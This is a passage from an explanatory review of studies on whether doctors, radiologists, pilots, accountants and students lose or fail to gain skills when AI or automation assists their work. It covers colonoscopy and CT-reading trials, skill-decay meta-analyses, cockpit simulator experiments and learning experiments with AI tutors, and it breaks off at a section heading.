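Sánchez also lists season and case mix as possible causes, and calls the finding a "signal", meaning a result that suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it. That label seems right, because the drop is too consistent to ignore but we can't tell from the study how much of it the AI caused.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

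Even if the AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. In the later period the doctors carried out 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, about four-fifths as many as before. Each doctor averaged fewer than 40 with AI, not counting the early ones that the researchers left out. It would be odd for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a fifth of their ability after so few procedures with AI.

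The researchers suspect that relying on AI made the doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal, take this as a sign that doctors wait for the software's markers and stop searching systematically. If the habit carried over to days without AI, doctors would find fewer adenomas even though they could still search properly when they tried.

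The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent searching while drawing the camera back out, which would have helped show whether they were rushing. If the doctors hurried on days when they knew the AI was off, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. That would be just as bad for patients, but a change in effort should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

The drop may also have been mainly in less dangerous growths. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before the AI and 0.063 afterwards, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a real change.

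Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in another letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist whose software checks every frame might spend more effort exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities it needs when the AI fails.

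But they go too far when they write that the Polish study shows reallocation "is already happening". The study measured a drop in one activity and no matching improvement in another. If the doctors had become better at exposing the bowel wall, one might expect that to help them on non-AI days too, but they did worse.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious than many of their readers. In their published reply to the letters, they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for clinical studies "to determine whether this effect is genuine". They stressed the need for careful control conditions.

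### Hospitals with and without the devices

The Polish researchers also raised the possibility that many trials overstate how much AI helps, because the same doctors perform colonoscopies with and without it. If using AI makes them worse at working alone, their results without it will be worse than in ordinary practice. At the Polish centres, results were better on AI days than on non-AI days (25.3% against 22.4%), but both were worse than the previous autumn.

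A much larger American study avoids this problem because its comparison group did not have the devices. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on hospitals run by the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans. The researchers picked facilities at random to receive AI devices. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with devices and went from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities. These figures cover more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists.

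A weakened comparison group therefore cannot explain the benefit in this study. Endoscopists who started with low rates gained about as much as those who started with high ones. Doctors did not change how long they spent withdrawing the camera and did not find more of the other kinds of lesion.

Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on the endoscopists' skill "remains undetermined". Their figures show how facilities performed once the devices were available, and better results with AI can hide a decline in how well doctors perform without it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 77.4% of the endoscopists who answered a survey supported the technology, but some feared that doctors would rely on it too much.

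If the health service switched the devices off for a few weeks at some of the 42 facilities, researchers could compare the doctors there with colleagues at the control facilities who had never used them, a comparison the Polish study lacked. Detection can also drift without any AI. It moved by less than a point across the 97 control facilities, but it could easily move much further at four small centres over a few months.

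### Two studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

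The researchers tracked adenoma detection with a cumulative sum, a method that shows gradual changes in performance. In its simplest form, the sum starts at zero and changes after every colonoscopy. With a target rate of 25%, finding an adenoma adds 0.75 and finding none subtracts 0.25. The sum stays near zero for a doctor who finds adenomas in a quarter of patients and keeps rising for one who finds them more often. If a doctor's skill fades and their detection rate drops below 25%, the sum starts to fall.

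Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they began using the AI got better at working without it over the three years, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

This counts against the idea that a doctor's skill inevitably wears away with exposure to AI. It's weaker evidence about doctors who use AI all the time, because these ones had regular practice without it. The researchers also looked for a trend after the AI arrived, and a one-off drop in the first weeks would be harder to see in such a trend than a steady decline. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. (The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish drop as worst among less experienced doctors. All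 of the Polish doctors were experienced.)

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors in the Japanese data found more large adenomas and more cancers in the patients examined without AI. They suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and argues that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and a doctor would probably notice a growth that large with or without AI.

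If Okumura is right, the matching left important differences between the two groups of patients. That matters less for the finding about skill, which is based on how the doctors' unaided results changed over time. If Henry and East are right, AI may distract doctors while it is on, but that would not show that they had lost skill. Their criticism also raises a problem for all of these studies, because the adenoma detection rate counts tiny and dangerous growths equally.

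The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study came from Norway in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also a senior researcher on the Polish study. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, the quality measure that Norway's national registry uses.

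The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI but showed no lasting gain or loss afterward.

| Study | How doctors used AI | What counted as a detection | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On some days, for about three months | Any adenoma | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
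| Okumura and colleagues | In half of the rooms, for three years | Any adenoma | No decline, and strong detectors improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | For one phase of about 180 colonoscopies each, after which the researchers removed it | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |

In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting detection rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds roughly to anything between a fall to 23% and a rise to 31%. The Polish estimate was 0.69, below that interval. So a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among these doctors, but a loss of two or three percentage points remains possible.

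Raw rates can be misleading. The less experienced doctors' combined rate rose from 31.9% before the AI to 36.3% after its removal, but three of the doctors with lower rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, the increase almost disappeared. The Polish researchers made the same kind of adjustment, and the drop they had found remained.

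Both results could be right. AI helps most with small polyps, and the Norwegian measure ignores those under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline that affected only them. The average could also hide a temporary dip. The experienced Norwegian doctors each performed about 170 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, so being less attentive for the first 20 would barely change the overall rate. The Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, so they may never have had time to get used to working without it.

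The Norwegian study has no group that worked without AI throughout, so it shares the main weakness of the Polish one. Something else could have improved detection over the same period and hidden a loss of skill. However, the Norwegian study followed more colonoscopies per doctor and removed the AI completely. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and general loss of skill look doubtful, but a smaller or shorter one is still possible.

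### What happened when radiologists stopped using AI

Before-and-after studies of colonoscopy are hard to interpret because patients vary from one month to the next. Researchers studying scans can avoid this problem by showing doctors the same images again.

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) studied three senior radiologists using 980 chest CT scans. The radiologists had first reported on these scans before they had any AI for chest CT. They then used AI for about 26 months to look for lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. After they stopped using it, each reread their own old scans without AI. Three months later, still without AI, they read the same scans again.

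In the original reports, the doctors noted at least one nodule in 37.8% of the scans. Immediately after they stopped using AI, they reported one in only 26.5%. After three months without it, the figure was 43.2%. The changes mainly involved nodules no larger than 5 mm.

Differences between patients cannot explain these changes, because the scans were identical. Differences in the task might explain part of the initial drop. The original reports were part of real medical care, where a missed nodule could harm someone, while the rereadings were for a study and used the images alone. When rereading, the radiologists may have taken less care, or lacked patient information that had prompted them to look harder the first time.

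That explanation can't account for the rise from 26.5% to 43.2%, because the radiologists did both rereadings in the same way. Something about them had changed in those three months, and an obvious possible reason is that they had got used to working without AI again. They had also already read all 980 scans once without help, so they may have remembered some or become more comfortable with the exercise.

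Recovery alone doesn't easily explain why the final figure is higher than the original one. If the radiologists had only regained the skill they had before the AI, they should have returned to about 37.8%. They may have learned from the AI to notice tiny nodules, or become more willing to report anything that looked like one. Whatever raised the figure above its starting point may also explain part of the rise back to that point.

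The study cannot settle this because it had no reference standard, meaning an independent judgement of which scans really contained nodules. Without one, a radiologist who finds more nodules looks the same as a radiologist who raises more false alarms. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 400 of the 980 scans really contain a nodule:

| Reading | Real nodules reported | False alarms | Total |
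|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after AI | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| Three months later, if skill improved | 380 | 43 | 423 |
| Three months later, if only the threshold fell | 338 | 85 | 423 |

The totals come from the study, and the rest is made up. In the last row, the radiologists demand less evidence before reporting a nodule than they did straight after using AI, but they are no better at telling one from a harmless blood vessel. Signal detection theory predicts roughly this mix of extra finds and extra false alarms when only the threshold for reporting changes. A change in threshold could also explain the initial drop. After two years of software pointing out small nodules, the radiologists may have stopped reporting faint spots that nothing had marked, even though they could see them as well as ever.

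The study supports the limited conclusion that the drop in reporting ended within three months without AI. The accountants in Rinta-Kahila's study needed about two years to recover, as well as training and outside help. Such a quick recovery fits a change in habit or threshold better than a loss of knowledge. It looks like slow adjustment in the models of lasting dependence, where people return to their earlier state once the cause is gone.

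The result comes from only three radiologists, all of whom were already senior before they used AI for this task. They also kept working as radiologists throughout, so they had plenty of scans on which to readjust. Wu and colleagues warn that the dip is a "potential vulnerability window". If a hospital's AI fails, its radiologists need to read scans well that same day, but those in the study may have been at their worst just after they lost the software.

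## How quickly do skills fade when automation does the work?

The studies of doctors cover at most about three years of work with AI. Other fields have a much longer history of automation. Airlines began flying computerised cockpits in the late 1970s, and since the early 1900s psychologists have studied how people lose skills they don't use.

Most of the psychologists' evidence concerns people who stop doing a task altogether. A radiologist who reviews an AI's drafts still looks at scans every day, so their skill may last longer than this evidence suggests. Pilots are a closer comparison, because they supervise from the cockpit while the automation flies.

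### Skills after a break from practice

The best-known figures come from a 1998 meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, by Arthur and colleagues. It drew on 53 articles whose authors had tested people before and after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, sets out the results, which take the form of a standardised difference:

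d = (average score after the break − average score before it) / standard deviation of the scores.

If scores follow a bell curve, d = −1 means the average person does about as well after the break as someone who ranked 84th from the top out of 100 before it.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Change in performance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
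| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 1 year | 3 | −1.27 |

(Elsewhere Tatel gives the last figure as −1.40.) People lost almost nothing within a day and more than one standard deviation after six months, but the loss did not grow steadily in between. Skills presumably don't recover by themselves between the second week and the second month, so the smaller loss at 29 to 90 days probably reflects different tasks in those studies.

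Performance fell more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical ones (0.75). It fell by 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy but by only 0.33 when they scored speed. Checking an AI's output is cognitive work in which accuracy matters most, so these averages suggest that reviewers may be prone to the larger losses. But Tatel warns that people can trade accuracy for speed. Someone who scores lower after a break may have lost skill or may have hurried.

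The steep loss in the first week is probably a poor guide to working skills, because Arthur and colleagues included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel repeated their analysis on studies from the same period but kept only procedural skills, defined as learned actions with a physical component, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube. Accuracy on these fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week. After more than a year it had fallen by 2.51, although that figure comes from only seven results.

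*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's work, draws on 457 reports. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after 13 months.

These rates may not apply to an experienced radiologist. They describe losses from the level people reached in training, and Tatel notes that few people become fluent during training. Nearly half of the breaks in the dissertation's main analysis lasted less than a week, and only 14 of 493 lasted more than a year. The analysis also leaves out visual search, the laboratory task that most resembles looking for a tumour on a scan.

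Studies of workplace training suggest slower decay. Wang's meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average drop of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the drop and the length of the break. According to Tatel, the meta-analysis included no breaks longer than 180 days.

*Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 more recent studies, 39 in medicine and one in aviation. Most found that competence declined over time. Retention depended on the quality of the initial training, later practice, personal factors and the complexity of the task. Novices who never practised after training lost skill faster than those who did. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after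 qualifying in it.

Skills don't fade at a single rate. A newly trained person who stops practising may lose much of what they learned within a year, but the meta-analyses contain little evidence about experts who keep working alongside a machine.

### Hand control and thinking in the cockpit

In an experiment reported in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

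In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same pattern appears in pilots who fly constantly but let automation do much of the work. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 career flight hours and 623 in the past year. All had trained in conventional navigation by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Only two sometimes switched off both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

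The pilots steered well without these aids. During the arrival phase, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments. They missed 15% of their speed assignments, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one later phase, they held their speed better without the flight director than with it, which a loss of manual skill does not easily explain.

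The pilots did much worse at navigation when they had to fly a route without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it onto each new leg. Seven of the 16 were at least two nautical miles off in judging where to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the route without a significant navigation error.

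The researchers also introduced faults in the instruments and secretly disabled the system that would have warned of them. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but many failed to respond correctly. When the altimeter gave a false reading, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All five pilots who had not checked the other altimeters, which were working, deviated that far, as did seven of the 11 who had checked.

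In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better on any of the faults. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues conclude that thinking skills fade more readily than hand control, which is fairly convincing when their results are taken together with other research. Mengelkoch's team found the same pattern by testing pilots before and after a break, and Arthur's meta-analysis found larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Casner's experiment cannot show this by itself, because it had no earlier scores for its pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Navigating without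 a map display at an unfamiliar airport may simply be harder than steering.

It is less clear that the 747 pilots had forgotten how to navigate. Almost all could still tune and follow a radio beacon, but four missed descents to altitudes they had just read aloud from the chart. The serious errors came when pilots did not keep checking where they were and what came next, so they may have lost the habit of checking more than the knowledge of how to navigate.

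The researchers regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suspect that these pilots' skills weakened over years of letting their minds wander while the computer flew. But the pilots may have made more mistakes only because they paid less attention in the simulator.

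### Recent practice counts for more than total experience

Researchers have repeatedly found that pilots who fly by hand more often do it better, as we would expect if automation erodes skill through lack of practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator, measuring the aircraft's path and how the pilots moved the controls. Hand-flying in the preceding few weeks affected performance more than a pilot's total career hours.

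Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested two groups of pilots with very different amounts of recent practice. The airline scheduled randomly selected pilots, which largely avoided a sample skewed toward confident volunteers. Near the end of a simulated flight the autopilot failed, and the pilots had to land by hand.

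| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average career flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (25.9%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The captains had more than four times as much experience as the first officers but did worse. There were only nine failures in all, so the difference in failure rates could be due to chance. But the captains' approaches were also less precise, with a combined measure of error more than twice the first officers' both sideways and vertically.

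Lack of practice may not explain the whole gap. The captains were 20 years older and flew a simulator of a much heavier aircraft. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate practice from age and experience, though they cite research that found no strong decline in experienced pilots' landing skills.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) extended the work to 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, who flew a precision approach by hand without the flight director. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. In their subtitle, Haslbeck and Hoermann write that automation "erodes" fine-motor skills, but their comparison cannot establish this because they did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying.

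These findings seem to conflict with Casner's, in which hand control held up well, but the two teams used different standards. Casner's team counted a course error only when the needle on the display reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's team used a stricter limit of one dot on the scale and also measured smaller deviations. A pilot could easily become less precise without making the larger errors that Casner's team counted.

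Pilots may not notice their skills fading. In a study described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. An organisation that asks reviewers whether they have kept their skills could therefore be falsely reassured.

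### The accountants' hidden loss

The accounting company that withdrew its depreciation software in 2015 shows how an office can lose a skill without noticing. Its accountants had relied on the software for at least seven years and possibly more than ten, as the two main papers on the case give different dates. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people from November 2016 to April 2017, including staff at the company that sold the software.

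According to the researchers, relying on the software made the accountants complacent, even though they remained legally responsible for the tax reports, which should have given them a strong reason to check the results. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully. One said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

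Scientific American reported that the accountants "had forgotten how to do several routine work tasks". Some of them probably had, but others had never known that one of the missing steps existed.

In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard. A manager can therefore discover that staff have lost a skill and still want the automation back.

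### Which of these skills resemble checking an AI?

Pilots keep their skill at steering an aircraft by hand well, though they lose precision. Steering by hand has little in common with reviewing a drafted report, so both findings are weak evidence about whether reviewers will keep their skills.

The false altimeter is a much better comparison. The pilots had a plausible but wrong reading and no automated warning. They had to notice the problem, look for independent evidence and stop following the faulty instrument. Most noticed the problem but failed to correct for it, so a test of reviewers should measure whether they correct an error as well as whether they point it out. A radiologist may have a harder job, because there might be no second reading of the scan to compare with the AI's.

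Assessing the software's figures was also similar to reviewing an AI's work. The accountants could judge whether a report looked complete, but they needed to understand the calculation to recognise that a step was missing. Likewise, a radiologist who signs drafts every day may remain familiar with how a report should look but lose practice at searching a scan for what the report leaves out.

Air traffic controllers also have to spot problems on a screen. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) describes a study of five military controllers. They were tested on a busy simulated scenario, had the chance to train, and were tested again after two to four months without further training. The paper reports no significant differences between the sessions, but with five people, some of whom were still handling real traffic, the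 study could easily have missed a decline.

### Who took the test twice?

Only a few of these studies followed the same people over time, which is the most direct way to measure a loss.

| Study | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mengelkoch and colleagues | The same pilots before and after four months without flying | They stopped flying completely, unlike pilots who supervise automation |
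| ten Hove and colleagues | The same five controllers, two to four months apart | Too few people |
| Casner and colleagues | Different tasks, performed by the same pilots in one day | No earlier scores |
| Ebbatson and colleagues | Pilots with more and less recent practice | Other differences between pilots |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | Long-haul captains and short-haul first officers | Age and aircraft also differed |
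| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Pilots with more and less recent practice | No tests of the same pilots over time |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Staff accounts of work before and after the software's withdrawal | No skill tests |

The studies in the meta-analyses measured performance before and after a break, but the figures for short and long breaks come from different studies using different tasks. None of the studies of pilots tested the same working pilots repeatedly over years of flying with automation. Decades of experience with autopilots have therefore produced good evidence that practice matters, but very little evidence about how quickly people lose skill while supervising a machine.

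### How fast do people relearn?

The oldest experiments on skill loss give the most encouraging evidence about recovery. In the early 1900s, as Tatel recounts, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another investigator returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, by then aged over 80. People in these studies typically restarted below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it. However, the tasks were simple, and the experimenters often tested only themselves or a few colleagues.

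The evidence on more complex work is mixed. Among the five air traffic controllers, the only expert fell below the required standard after 18 months without handling complex traffic, and took five training sessions before the second test. A novice who had been away from such traffic for just as long met the standard without extra training. Tatel also cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore soldiers' lost skills.

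Wu's radiologists took up to three months to recover their skills, and the accountants took about two years. Neither case shows how quickly people retrain in general, a gap that Gan and Gan also point out. Minimum-practice rules for pilots and reactor operators are meant to prevent skill loss.

Rapid relearning also makes skill loss harder to measure. If a test contains many cases, people improve as they work through it, so their average score overstates how well they did at the start. Tatel therefore recommends separating what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. For a hospital whose AI fails without warning, the score on the first few scans is more useful than the average.

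## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill to check it?

The doctors and pilots in the studies of skill loss had learned their work before automation took over part of it, as had most of today's reviewers. Their successors will learn with AI from the start, so they risk never acquiring the skill in the first place, which is known as never-skilling.

Never-skilling would spread slowly and be easy to miss. Suppose the imaginary hospital's ten radiologists have 30-year careers, so the hospital replaces one every three years. If only half of the new radiologists learn to read scans well without AI, the share who can do so falls from 100% to 75% after 15 years and to 50% after 30. By then, no radiologists who learned before AI are left to teach new ones. The average fall is less than two percentage points a year, which would be hard to detect in an annual audit.

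In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that education has been the main way societies recover from technological change. When machines took over some kinds of work, the next generation learned to do others. This recovery depends on students learning when they study, and Fan points out that they now hand much of the harder thinking to AI. Fan does not claim that AI has damaged learning on a large scale. AI companies' usage data cover millions of conversations but don't measure what users can do alone, while the experiments that test this have involved about a thousand people at most.

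*AI as Teammate* cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who learn with AI pick up the skills they need to supervise it. They ran the trial at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The 52 participants wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran. Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked.

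Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and explaining faults). The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

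The gap was largest on debugging, the part of the quiz most like a reviewer's job. The programmers without AI had more practice at it, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. This extra practice plausibly explains the larger gap, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results by type of question.

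More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior. The trial therefore mainly tested how experienced programmers learn a new tool, and beginners learning to program might respond differently.

Results varied enormously with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

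| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
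| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. But people chose their own way of working, so the gap may partly reflect what they already knew. Someone who already understands this kind of programming can ask a good question about concepts, while someone who is lost may keep asking the AI to fix things. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

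### Answers on request in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without notes or devices. The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a chat tutor based on GPT-4, either a plain version or one that was given the correct solutions and offered hints without revealing them.

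| During practice | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain tutor | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the tutors come from adding the estimated effects to the average without AI.)

The plain tutor lowered exam scores by 17% in relative terms, or about five percentage points. The similar figure in Shen and Tamkin's trial is in percentage points, so the programmers' loss was much larger. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no effect on exam scores, so even a well-designed tutor can make students look more capable than they are.

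The plain tutor gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so students might have learned its mistakes. Medical educators call this mis-skilling, acquiring a faulty skill that passes for a real one. If mis-skilling explained the students' losses on the exam, those losses should have been largest on problems whose practice versions the tutor usually got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern for logical errors and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors. They think the students used the tutor as a crutch, and the most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?"

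Students who used the plain tutor did not think they had learned less, much as the airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant, GPT-5, available, and the other group worked without it. The researchers gave the assistant the solution to every problem, so wrong answers cannot explain the results. After the series, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

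| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. The improved version tested everyone before giving anyone access to the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In that version, the difference in how often people skipped problems could be due to chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

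In the improved version, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Those who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, more than the 77% for people who never had access to it. Having an assistant available but not using it is unlikely to improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Self-selection may also explain part of the gap between people who sought answers and people who sought hints.

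Participants took the test moments after losing access to the assistant, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Some may have been annoyed or slow to start trying again. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Medical novices who improved

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, found a large benefit in a task much closer to the imaginary hospital's. They ran two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with medical students who had no experience of diagnosing from scans. After a one-hour lecture and a workshop on ten cases, each student judged whether the nodules on 30 chest scans were cancerous. The AI outlined each nodule, listed features such as its size and density, and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

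One of the experiments, with 240 participants, tested whether students could work alone after using the AI. A third of them saw the AI's output for the first 15 scans and then judged the other 15 without it. They got 88% of these right, compared with 78% for students who had never had AI, and they caught 10 percentage points more of the cancers. Another third saw the AI's outlines and probabilities only in the workshop and got 82% right.

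The other experiment, with 336 students, gives a more mixed picture:

| AI in the workshop | AI while judging scans | Accuracy | Share of cancers caught, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – |
| Yes | No | 71% | 5 points lower |
| No | Yes | 75% | 9 points lower |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 5 points higher |

(The two 5-point differences are of borderline statistical significance.)

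Students who had AI at only one stage were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more cancers. A hospital might well prefer extra false alarms to extra missed cancers.

This experiment also comes closest to testing whether people who learn with AI can check it. On the five scans where the AI was wrong, students using it followed its prediction 35% of the time if their workshop had included the AI and 33% if it had not. The workshop made them more willing to accept correct predictions but no better at rejecting wrong ones. The students who improved most used AI on 15 scans and then worked alone. They became better at diagnosis, which ought to help them check an AI, but He and colleagues did not report testing them with wrong predictions.

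If every trainee learns from the same AI, they might all acquire the same blind spots, which would make a second opinion less useful. He and colleagues tested this by combining students' answers into simulated committees of three. Committees of students who had practised with AI got 93% of the last 15 scans right, compared with 82% for students who had never had it, and their members were less likely to make the same mistakes as each other. In both experiments, committees of students who had AI only in the workshop did not show this reduction in shared mistakes.

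### Gains that lasted

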